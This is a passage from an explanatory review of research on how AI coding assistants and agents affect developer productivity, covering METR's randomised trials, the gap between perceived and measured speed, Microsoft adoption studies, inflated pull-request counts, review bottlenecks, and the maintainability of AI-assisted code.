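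5. Developers usually recorded their screens while they worked. They submitted the finished change, made any corrections that reviewers asked for, and reported how long it had all taken.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and the average task took two hours. Every developer worked under both conditions, so one unusually fast person couldn't skew the result much. The developers also wrote the task list before the coin flips, so they couldn't look more productive by splitting their work into more pull requests. The company trials may be vulnerable to that kind of splitting.

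### How to get from task times to 19%

The measure is the percentage change in the time a task takes:

change = (average time with AI / average time without AI) − 1

If a bug takes 100 minutes to fix without AI and 119 minutes with it, the fix takes 19% longer. People usually call this "19% slower", but the developer's speed has fallen by 16%, because the developer now does in 119 minutes what used to take 100.

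By chance, the coin can give one group harder tasks. The simple averages showed AI tasks taking 34% longer. But the developers' own forecasts, made before the coin flips, suggested that these tasks were somewhat harder to begin with. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 for tasks assigned by coin flip to allow AI and 0 for the others. The coefficient β measures the remaining difference between tasks that the developers expected to take equally long. A β of 0.174 corresponds to a 19% increase, because e^0.174 is 1.19.

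The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The true effect on these developers could therefore have been close to zero, but the trial gives little evidence that AI sped them up.

Other ways of calculating the slowdown gave similar answers. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the times the developers reported. Reviewers had not reached 27 of the tasks by the end of the trial, so Becker and colleagues had to estimate how long the corrections would take. Two deliberately extreme assumptions about those tasks gave slowdowns of 14% and 23%.

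### Feeling faster

Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result, and offered them money for accuracy. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the predictions and the result come to:

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
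| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The most surprising number here is the developers' estimate after the trial that AI had cut their time by 20%, even though they had worked with the tools for months.

The developers could tell a long job from a short one, but they misjudged AI's effect on how long the work took. Their forecasts correlated reasonably well with the actual times, at 0.59 for tasks without AI and 0.64 for tasks with it.

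Time spent working with AI may have felt shorter because the work was less tiring. Some developers said it took less effort, although others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible on the screen.

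METR's developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is a problem for much of the other evidence on AI coding. A review by Wittig and colleagues found that studies used participants' impressions of time as often as objective measurements. It also concluded that studies measure time so differently that readers can usually compare only the direction of the results, such as whether people got faster or slower, and METR's developers got the direction wrong. Builders who estimate how long their app would have taken by hand are relying on the same kind of impression.

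### What slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to settle any one of them, so the explanations below are suggestive.

Familiarity with the code is one of the better-supported explanations. AI slowed developers more on tasks where they rated themselves as experienced, and on tasks they could do without looking much up. Several found it very useful for unfamiliar work. One developer, who had never written Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares code), thought writing them would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said an agent could never beat the dedicated maintainer of a specialised part of the code.

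Much of what a maintainer knows isn't written down. A maintainer might know that an odd-looking line keeps old data working, but the AI doesn't and may delete it. One participant compared the AI to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place.

The size of the projects made this worse. Developers reported having to find and undo changes the tools had made to unrelated parts of the code. One said that a large reorganisation of the code had introduced as many errors as it fixed.

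Quality standards mattered because the developers couldn't submit whatever the AI gave them. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, all of them had to change some of it, and 56% often had to make major changes. METR also had preliminary evidence that agents working alone with Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the core of a task right on several of these projects but left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. Someone vibe coding a photo editor for personal use might never notice these problems, but in a project with strict reviewers, someone has to fix them before the task is finished.

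In the recordings, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and about 4% waiting for it. On a 119-minute task, that is roughly 11 minutes of checking and 5 of waiting. Writing prompts took more time. AI must have saved some time on typing and searching, but not enough to make up for the extra work.

None of this explains why the developers used AI on tasks where it didn't help, since they were free to ignore it. If they had judged correctly when it would help, AI should have had about zero effect at worst. Becker and colleagues therefore count the developers' over-optimism as both a finding and a cause of the slowdown.

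The researchers found little support for several more technical explanations. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, so the unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown. Developers rarely cheated, using AI in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks randomly assigned to be done without it.

One of the unclear explanations, that AI led developers to expand their tasks, could change how to read the 19% slowdown. When AI was allowed, developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast, though the difference could be due to chance. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, later estimated that finished changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when AI was allowed, among the ten developers with suitable data. The developers got more done in the extra time if the added code was useful, but not if the AI was just wordy. Developers who said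 that AI had led them to expand their tasks lost less time than the others, which is evidence against expanded tasks as the main cause of the slowdown.

### The main objections

The most obvious objection is the small sample of 16 people. Randomly assigning 246 tasks makes the comparison more precise than the sample size suggests, but it doesn't make these 16 people representative of programmers in general. Becker and colleagues write that the result doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, and that it is consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

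That exception covers most of the AI-built desktop programs discussed earlier. A new photo editor doesn't start with a million lines of code, and nobody has five years of private knowledge about it. The trial is therefore little help in judging whether the RasterLab developer saved time. It is more relevant to a company that wants agents to maintain a large program its own engineers know well.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares the METR result with the toy web server trial and attributes the difference to task complexity. Complexity probably contributed, but the developers also differed in experience, familiarity with the code, and the tools they used, so comparing the two trials can't separate these causes.

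A second objection is that the developers had too little practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before, though nearly all had used chat tools such as ChatGPT. METR gave them basic training. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they left out each developer's first eight AI tasks, and they saw no clear improvement over the first 50 hours with Cursor.

Two developers in the trial had more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor, and their results were opposite. One took about 25% less time with AI. AI slowed down the other, who later told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the trial. Critics could cite the first result as a sign that skill eventually helps, but including the second developer moves the estimate for the most practised users to about zero.

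In a reply reproduced on Willison's blog, one of the researchers conceded that some skills might take hundreds of hours to learn and that the trial couldn't test this. The researcher added that testing only heavy users could mislead, because they may have become worse at programming without AI, which would make AI look more helpful even if it hadn't improved. It's hard to say which baseline is right.

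The third objection is the study's age, since developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Claude Opus 4 came out. Becker and colleagues replied that most of the models were among the best available at the time, and that future models might well speed up the same people. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant who worked on the code of the discussion site LessWrong said he could believe that AI had slowed him down at the beginning, but found it much harder to believe by the time METR published the result, because the models could do far more with less guidance.

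### The second trial

METR started a new trial in August 2025, when developers were moving to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results that February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, many from smaller or newer projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The coin flips worked as before, but the pay fell to $50 an hour.

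| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign here means that AI saved time. For the returning developers, a task that took 100 minutes without AI took 82 minutes with it. METR's post calls this a "speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread. The estimate for these developers had changed from a slowdown to a speed-up of about the same size, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, wrongly says it was essentially unchanged.

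The returning developers' result suggests a large improvement in less than a year, and the two intervals overlap only between 2% and 9%. But that result comes from just ten people, and its interval includes zero.

The new developers' result is harder to explain. If familiar code and huge projects caused the original slowdown, people on smaller and newer projects should have gained more from AI than the returning developers did, but their estimated gain was smaller. The intervals are wide, so this may be chance. It may also be due to which developers and tasks ended up in the trial, a problem METR considers serious enough to call its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement.

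### What happens when people refuse to work without AI

A trial like METR's needs developers who will do half their tasks without AI. By late 2025, more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work that way, although the lower pay probably contributed too. Among the participants METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

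Leaving out those tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes by hand, and AI cuts seven of them to 95 minutes and the other three to 25.

- If she submits all ten, the average with AI is (7 × 95 + 3 × 25) / 10 = 74 minutes, a saving of 26%.
- If she holds back the three that AI does best, the average is 95 minutes, a saving of 5%.

The coin flips are perfectly fair in both cases, but they can't put back tasks that never reached the coin.

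The same bias affects which developers take part, because those who gain the most from AI lose the most by giving it up and are the most likely to decline. A third bias arose after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mainly abandon the longest tasks, the remaining tasks done without AI look quicker than they should, which again makes AI look worse by comparison.

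METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. The selection seems to have affected a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

This conclusion is only probable, because other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. Developers often started an agent and then worked on something else while it ran. If an agent ran for 40 minutes and its user spent ten of them giving instructions and checking the result, the user could reasonably log either ten or 40 minutes. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests they wrote. And developers who have spent months working through agents may have become slower at working by hand.

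### Tasks that exist only because of AI

Even if every participant cooperates fully, a trial of this kind misses part of what AI changes, because people choose different work when they have it. In a May note, METR (2026) separates three measures: the speed-up on tasks people would have done anyway, the speed-up on tasks they choose once they have AI, and the increase in the value of their work.

Suppose a developer used to spend an eight-hour day fixing bugs. With AI, the same bugs take six hours. She uses the other two hours to build a dashboard that tracks bug reports. The dashboard would have taken 20 hours by hand, and she thinks it is worth about as much as four hours of bug fixing.

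| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up on old tasks | 8 / 6 | 1.33 times |
| Speed-up on new tasks | (8 + 20) / 8 | 3.5 times |
| Increase in value | (8 + 4) / 8 | 1.5 times |

All three numbers are correct for the same day. She would probably tell a friend the second one. Builders of AI-made apps tend to give the same kind of number. A hobbyist may truthfully say that an app would have taken two years by hand, but most hobbyists would never have started without AI. METR's trials are closer to the first measure, because the developers had to be willing to do every task without AI.

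### What METR has measured since

With its original design in trouble, METR tried several cheaper methods in 2026. None of them compares randomly assigned work with and without AI.

One, METR (2026), collected 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its staff produced in January and had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. Comparing the estimates with the time people actually spent gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times. The researcher treats this as a soft upper bound and thinks the real productivity gain is substantially lower. The method also counts jobs like the dashboard at the full time they would have taken by hand.

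METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April. Their median estimates were that AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. They also recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. They were different people doing different work, so they might be right, but the developers in the trial had been just as confident that AI was helping them while it was slowing them down.

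METR has doubts about these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of ten times or more. METR could check the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Kwa tried to avoid self-reports altogether by starting from a company's code output. Anthropic had said that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The simplest version of Kwa's calculation is

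gain in research output = M^s

where M is the increase in code and s is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, the gain is the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

That is more than the earlier formula for a fixed project would allow. If half the work speeds up and the other half doesn't, the whole can't go more than twice as fast. Kwa, however, lets extra code partly replace other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about which to run. He argues that this must be happening to some extent, because code output couldn't have risen eightfold if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work and that work went no faster.

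Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5 times, after allowing for AI speeding up important code less than routine code. If AI code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, a rough midpoint from METR's first trial, the gain falls to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on 11 weeks of work with company data and interviews. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence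 METR found most informative. The assessment measures how fast a laboratory improves its AI models, which also depends on computing power and is very different from how fast a developer fixes bugs.

The newest measurement, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, is another randomised trial. It avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI and randomly assigning them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants all had the same task, speeding up a program that gives an AI model additional training, and eight hours of their own working time to do it.

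People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered a single task, which suited agents well because a computer could score the result by timing the program. Still, a gain that size between two models used in the same year shows how quickly a trial of AI tools goes out of date, and METR's first trial tested models several generations older than either.

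Nobody in the November trial had to work without AI, so nobody had a reason to drop out or hold back tasks. That also means an employer can't use the trial to estimate how much longer the job would have taken without AI. METR could add a third group that does the same task without AI. Developers couldn't hold back the tasks that AI does best, because everyone would be assigned the same one. METR would still have to find experienced developers willing to spend eight hours in that group.

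## What happened when companies gave their developers coding agents?

Developers who took up coding agents at work generally merged more pull requests. At Microsoft, early users merged about 24% more than they probably would have otherwise, and the gain lasted for the four months researchers tracked. The amount of extra working software is less clear, because a pull request can be almost any size and usually needs review.

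These studies did not assign the agents at random, so their results depend on finding a fair comparison. But the studies cover thousands of people doing their normal jobs.

### Who took up the agents at Microsoft

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from 5 January to 29 April 2026. The company offered them two agents that run in a command-line window, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, the latter made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study measures only what the newer agents added.

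Only some divisions and individuals had access to Claude Code, so to study who chose to start using a coding agent, the researchers looked only at Copilot CLI use among engineers who did not have Claude Code.

Colleagues were the strongest influence the researchers found. If more than a quarter of the people under an engineer's manager's manager had recently used the tool, the engineer's odds of trying it in a given week were 216% higher than if none had. For an engineer with a 5% chance of starting that week, this would raise the chance to about 14%. The odds were also 82% higher if the engineer's own manager used it. The researchers can't tell how much of this comes from people copying one another and how much from similar people working together.

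Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the new tool but had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it, possibly because they could go back to a familiar tool. The most active engineers, who had been creating at least two pull requests a week, were more likely both to try it and to keep using it. Junior engineers were slightly less likely to try it.

One senior engineer said in a survey that a coding assignment often needed five to ten clarifying prompts, plus several more about errors, with each round taking 10 to 15 minutes. The engineer still found this useful because they could attend meetings or review other people's work while waiting.

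### Comparing users with non-users

Since the people who took up agents were already busier, comparing their output directly with everyone else's would have been misleading. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a more elaborate relative of difference-in-differences:

1. They took engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before that.
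2. They sampled engineers who never used either agent, split them at random into ten groups, and calculated how many pull requests each group merged per person per day.
3. A statistical model learned from the 461 days before the rollout how the ten groups' output moved in relation to the users' output.
4. The model then predicted, from the ten groups' output after the rollout, what the users would have merged without agents.

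The users merged 24.0% more than predicted, with a 95% interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. Holidays and company-wide deadlines affect both groups, so they shouldn't distort the result.

The researchers also ran the method as if the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025. They got −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%, so the method doesn't seem to produce false gains.

This check can't rule out something that happened only to the users in January. People often pick up a new tool just as they start a busy project. In their GitHub study, Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Developers who adopted it were still making about 23% more commits months later. Docker itself may have caused some of that increase, and commits are not merged pull requests, so the 23% can't simply be subtracted from Microsoft's gain. But the possible bias is about as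 large as that whole gain.

The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, but the intervals overlap so much that the drop may be chance. In an earlier study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, the gain had disappeared by the third month. The Microsoft data stop on 29 April because the company announced soon afterwards that most engineers would lose Claude Code and have to switch to Copilot CLI.

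Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared each engineer's weeks with and without agents. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used agents on three days than in weeks when they didn't use them, and 50% more in weeks with five or more days of use. The heaviest weeks may have contained more of the simple work that agents do well, so we can't conclude that using an agent every day would raise an engineer's output by half.

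Copilot CLI users merged 24.9% more in weeks when they used it, while Claude Code users merged only 11.4% more, even though developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code at the time. The researchers suggest that people used the tools for different jobs, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's way of working better. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the study.

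Whether a 24% gain pays for the tokens depends on what the extra pull requests are worth. Even the $2,000 monthly bill mentioned earlier pays for itself if it makes the work of a developer who costs $15,000 a month about 13% more valuable. But some users spend far more. Murphy-Hill and colleagues quote a *Fortune* report that the top user at Meta averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which would cost over $1.4 million at $5 per million. Most of those tokens were probably cached input, though. At the 75 cents per million that agent sessions typically averaged, the bill would be closer to $210,000, which is still the monthly cost of 14 developers.

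### More typing and more deleting

Pull requests only show finished changes. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looked at keystrokes instead, using logs from code editors made by the software company JetBrains. It compared 400 developers who used the company's AI assistant every month from April to October 2024 with 400 who never used it.

From October 2022 to September 2024, the number of characters AI users typed per month grew by an average of 587 each month, compared with 75 for non-users. After two years, AI users were typing about 14,000 more characters a month than at the start, or roughly 350 lines of code at 40 characters a line.

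Deletions grew by 102 a month among AI users and by 7.6 among non-users. For every 100 extra characters they typed, AI users made about 17 extra deletions and non-users about 10. AI users also switched back to their editor from other windows slightly more often each month, while non-users did so less often.

Developers' opinions were more uniformly positive. In a separate survey of 62 developers who used AI, 82.3% said it had made them more productive, and only two said it had made them less productive. Half had noticed no change in how often they edited their code. The survey and the logs cover different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone misjudged their own habits, though METR's first trial showed how easily developers can do so.

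The logs can't show that AI caused the extra typing. The researchers fitted one straight trend to the whole two years, including a month before ChatGPT came out. They only counted people still using the assistant in 2024 as AI users, which left out those who tried it and gave up. The "non-users" may have used other companies' AI tools.

The measure is also outdated. The logs end before coding agents became common, and a developer who directs Claude Code all day may type hardly any code, so their measured productivity would collapse.

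### What a pull request count measures

A pull request count has the opposite weakness, because it can rise when nobody has done any more work. For example, an agent adding an Undo command to a photo editor could produce the same program with one pull request or with four, by submitting the history list, the changes to the drawing tools, the menu item and the tests separately.

Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (*GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, 2026) tested whether this kind of splitting was inflating the numbers. They followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025, when most were using Copilot inside their code editors. In the weeks when engineers used Copilot most, they completed 40.5% more pull requests than in their own weeks without it, after adjusting for hours spent coding.

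The gain was largest for pull requests that touched seven or more files. Engineers completed 11% more of these in weeks of light use, 47% more in moderate weeks and 70% more in heavy ones. If they had been splitting the same work into smaller pieces, the extra pull requests should have been mostly small.

The researchers also checked several other explanations for the gain. Heavy use of Copilot in Word and Outlook wasn't associated with more pull requests, so the gain didn't just reflect weeks when engineers were more energetic and used more AI in general. An engineer's use of Copilot barely predicted teammates' output, which suggests that team deadlines weren't responsible either.

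The size test is good evidence against splitting, but it can't rule out padding, because AI may make the same change bigger. If a fix that once touched five files now touches eight, it moves into the "large" group even though the engineer has done the same job. Kwa estimated that changes in METR's first trial were longer when developers could use AI, which suggests that this does happen.

Figures from the analytics company Faros AI point the same way. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the company collected data on more than 10,000 developers in 1,255 teams in 2025. Teams that used a lot of AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, and the average pull request grew by 154%. Taken together:

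- pull requests per task: 1.98 / 1.21 ≈ 1.6 times as many
- code per task: 1.98 × 2.54 / 1.21 ≈ 4.2 times as much

This calculation is rough because it multiplies averages, and teams that embrace AI may differ in other ways. If it is roughly right, most of the additional code went into making each task bigger. Counting pull requests would have suggested that output had doubled, when teams had finished about a fifth more tasks.

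Raw counts without a comparison group are even less informative. *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (Li, Ye and Olowoniyi, 2026) reports that vLLM, an open-source program for running AI models, went from 38 merged pull requests a month in 2023 to an average of 797 between January 2025 and June 2026. The typical pull request stayed about the same size, so splitting work into smaller ones doesn't explain the increase. But vLLM was also becoming popular and gaining about ten contributors a month, and more people were using AI models. Li and colleagues attribute over 99% of the growth to humans because almost none of the pull requests came from automated accounts. That doesn't rule out AI's help, since a developer can have Claude Code write a change and submit it from a personal account.

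The size of a pull request also varies widely between workplaces. In the Copilot trial at Accenture, developers completed an average of one pull request every eight weeks. A group of Claude users on public GitHub projects averaged 4.8 a day, nearly 270 times that rate.

### Better models, same output

The figure of 4.8 a day comes from Hua (2026), *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. On 12 June 2026, when users had had Claude Fable 5 for only three days, a US export control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. This gave Hua an unusual natural experiment, because the users all lost the model at the same time and not by choice.

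Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. When Fable 5 was suspended, most of the first group fell back on Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test. The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available than during the suspension, but the 95% interval, −1.4 to +4.3, includes zero. The developers didn't slow down without Fable 5 either. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before it came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the suspension.

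Hua also looked at six upgrades to other Claude models in 2026. Developers who switched to the new version merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. The new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on the benchmark.

This result suggests that a better score doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. But the test had little chance of finding an improvement in the merge rate, because even before Fable 5 appeared, its users were merging 92.7% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. The typical wait was under half an hour. For these developers, "merged" mostly means that they decided to keep their own change.

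Even after access returned, only about 27% of the group's pull requests named Fable 5, so a lot of developers weren't using the model Hua wanted to test. Hua also compared a very good model with a slightly better one, rather than comparing developers who had agents with developers who didn't.

The result may still be compatible with METR's November trial, in which people with Fable 5 did a fixed task 1.8 times as fast as people with Opus 4.6. A developer who finishes a change sooner may stop for the day or try something harder, and either would leave the number of submitted changes the same.

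Other evidence suggests that new models sometimes do raise output. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code in Demirer and colleagues' data, the gain in commits had levelled off by autumn 2025 but rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November.

Some workplace studies of earlier tools also found no change. Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite two that measured the number of commits, one of 39 developers at a single company over two years and one of three software teams. But both compared output before and after the tools arrived, so a seasonal lull or a difficult project could have hidden a gain.

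### When reviewers can't keep up

Companies normally require someone other than the author to approve a change, so more pull requests mean more work for reviewers. Suppose a team submits 40 pull requests a week, each takes an hour to review, and the team has 45 hours for reviewing. If agents raise submissions by 24%, reviewing them all would take 49.6 hours. The team can review and merge only 45 a week, 12.5% more than before, so the backlog grows by about five a week. After ten weeks, a new pull request waits about a week for review.

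*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the pressure on code reviewers at a large multinational company where developers have wide access to AI tools. Some people in the industry think human review keeps companies from getting the gains they paid for, while others think a person must remain responsible at every step. The researchers warn that when reviewers can't keep up, changes may wait longer and get less careful checking. The people they interviewed thought several approaches seemed promising and hoped to leave reviewers more time for important, high-level concerns.

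The size of the changes adds to the problem. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents and found that the typical Claude Code pull request was about eight times as large as those in the other groups and waited longer for its first review. Pull requests from GitHub's Copilot agent needed several human reviews each. Among the teams Faros AI tracked, those with high AI use spent 91% more time on review.

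The evidence on code review is mixed. Heilman and colleagues found that engineers also reviewed more of their coworkers' work in weeks when they used Copilot heavily, so reviewing at Microsoft seems to have at least partly kept pace in 2025. In three studies that Wittig and colleagues examined, the wait for a review or approval rose in one, fell in another and didn't clearly change in the third.

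Demirer and colleagues put the bottleneck into a formula. Software passes through stages, from lines of code to commits, pull requests and releases, and each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort. If the arriving work grows by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, the stage's output grows by

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Here θ is how heavily the stage depends on the arriving work, and σ is how easily that work can replace human effort. They estimate from their GitHub data that σ is 0.25, so the arriving work replaces human effort poorly and ρ is −3.

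If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by eight raises that output by 26%, and no amount of code would raise it by more. Only part of this gain carries through to the following stage. This helps explain why lines of code rose so much more than releases in the GitHub study.

The formula treats human effort at the later stages as fixed, but a company can raise the limit by moving people from writing code to reviewing it, or by having agents do part of the review. A hobbyist making a photo editor alone can skip review altogether by merging all the code unread, as many of the developers in Hua's sample may have done.

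### Why the results don't add up to one number

These studies give estimates from almost nothing to 65%, even though most of them count pull requests:

| Source | Comparison | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Early agent users and their predicted output without agents | Pull requests merged | +24% |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | The same engineer's weeks with five or more days of use and with none | Pull requests merged | +50% |
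| Heilman and colleagues | The same engineer's heaviest-use and no-use weeks, at similar coding hours | Pull requests completed | +40.5% |
| Demirer and colleagues | Adopters of agents that work alongside them and similar developers a year earlier | Pull requests created | +65% |
| Hua | Developers who switched to a newer model and those who didn't | Pull requests merged | +2.4% |

An average of these figures would have no clear meaning, because the developers started with different tools. Demirer and colleagues' adopters were moving to agents from whatever they used before, the Microsoft engineers already had Copilot, and Hua's developers already had a strong agent. Even the two Microsoft studies are hard to combine, because Heilman and colleagues hold coding time constant. If Copilot lets an engineer finish the same work in six hours instead of eight, their method doesn't count the two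 hours saved.

The measures vary even more across the wider research. Wittig and colleagues found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in 45 papers, and a typical paper used about five. Many of the measures have similar names but record different things. Some researchers timed tasks in minutes, some calculated a percentage change, and others asked developers whether they felt faster. The time until a change is approved also differs from the time until it is merged.

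A developer who disagrees with the survey statement "My productivity has improved" could mean that it stayed the same or that it got worse.

The choice of measure affects how good AI looks. Of the results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measurements. The gap was wider between results that researchers only described as a tendency (82% positive) and those they tested statistically (54%). Wittig and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because one paper can contribute several results.

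Researchers could in principle adjust for differences between studies, such as developer experience or task difficulty, but the papers rarely report the same factors. Wittig and colleagues found 44 such factors, 38 of which appeared in only one paper. Developer experience, the most common, appeared in six.

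## Does AI-written software cost more to maintain?

AI-written software probably costs more to maintain when it keeps changing and nobody tidies the code, but the extra cost is hard to measure. In a trial that ended in early 2025, developers extended AI-assisted code about as quickly as code written without AI. But open-source projects that adopted the Cursor editor ended up with much more complex code. In 2026 benchmarks, AI agents also had trouble keeping their own programs working through repeated changes.

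### Why upkeep can cost more than the build

A program needs work from the day it comes out. Camera makers release new raw formats, Apple changes what programs may do on a Mac, and libraries the program relies on turn out to have security holes. Users also report bugs and ask for features.

Suppose a photo editor costs $2,000 in tokens to build, as Photon Studio's first version did, and then needs five hours of maintenance a month from someone whose time is worth $50 an hour. Maintenance would cost $3,000 a year, or $15,000 over five years. If awkward code made every job take a fifth longer, it would add $3,000 over those five years, which is more than the build cost in tokens.

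Duplicated code can be slow to change, even if it took minutes to write. If an agent writes the same colour calculation separately for the brightness tool, the contrast tool and the export command, a later fix to one copy leaves the other two wrong until someone finds and fixes them.

Tangled structure causes similar trouble. The code that opens pictures may begin as a short function for JPG files. Each new format adds a branch, and some branches need special cases. Eventually a change made for one camera can stop another camera's files from opening, and anyone who wants to change a line has to read the whole function first.

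Maintenance cost also depends on whether anyone understands the code. A developer who wrote an app's Undo command by hand may remember why it ignores the selection tool. Someone who accepted AI-written code without reading it won't know, and neither will an agent starting a new session, unless a note from an earlier session explains it.

### Handing the code to someone else

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how easy code is to maintain by giving it to other developers and timing them. Their study, *Echoes of AI*, involved 151 developers, 95% of them professionals, and ran between October 2024 and January 2025.

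In the first phase, 76 developers extended a Java recipe-search program of about 2,500 lines so that users could also search by time. The 39 who used AI tools, mostly Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, had a median completion time 30.7% shorter than that of the other 37. The researchers gave the tools to people who already preferred working with them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

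In the second phase, 75 other developers each received one of the finished versions, chosen at random, and added a search by cost. None of them could use AI.

| Second-phase result | Extending AI-assisted code (40 people) | Extending other code (35 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Code quality score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Share of code covered by tests | 70% | 70% |
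| Developers' own rating of their productivity, from 1 to 5 | 3.95 | 4.06 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more with AI-assisted code, so the trial is consistent with either a large speedup or a moderate slowdown.

The trial was also smaller than planned. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, the chance was about 57%, and only 17% for a small effect. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so for many of them the researchers replaced the recorded time with the person's own estimate, to the nearest half hour.

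The results for the code itself were mixed. People who inherited AI-assisted code were more likely than those who inherited code written without AI to make an already complicated function worse (55% against 31%), but they were also more likely to simplify one (20% against 9%). The quality score comes from CodeScene, which employs the lead researcher.

The main limitation is that the second developer changed a small program only once. One participant thought the actual code changes took less than five minutes. Duplicated code seldom causes trouble that soon, because the copies are still identical and nobody has yet needed to fix one of them.

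### Eight hundred projects that adopted Cursor

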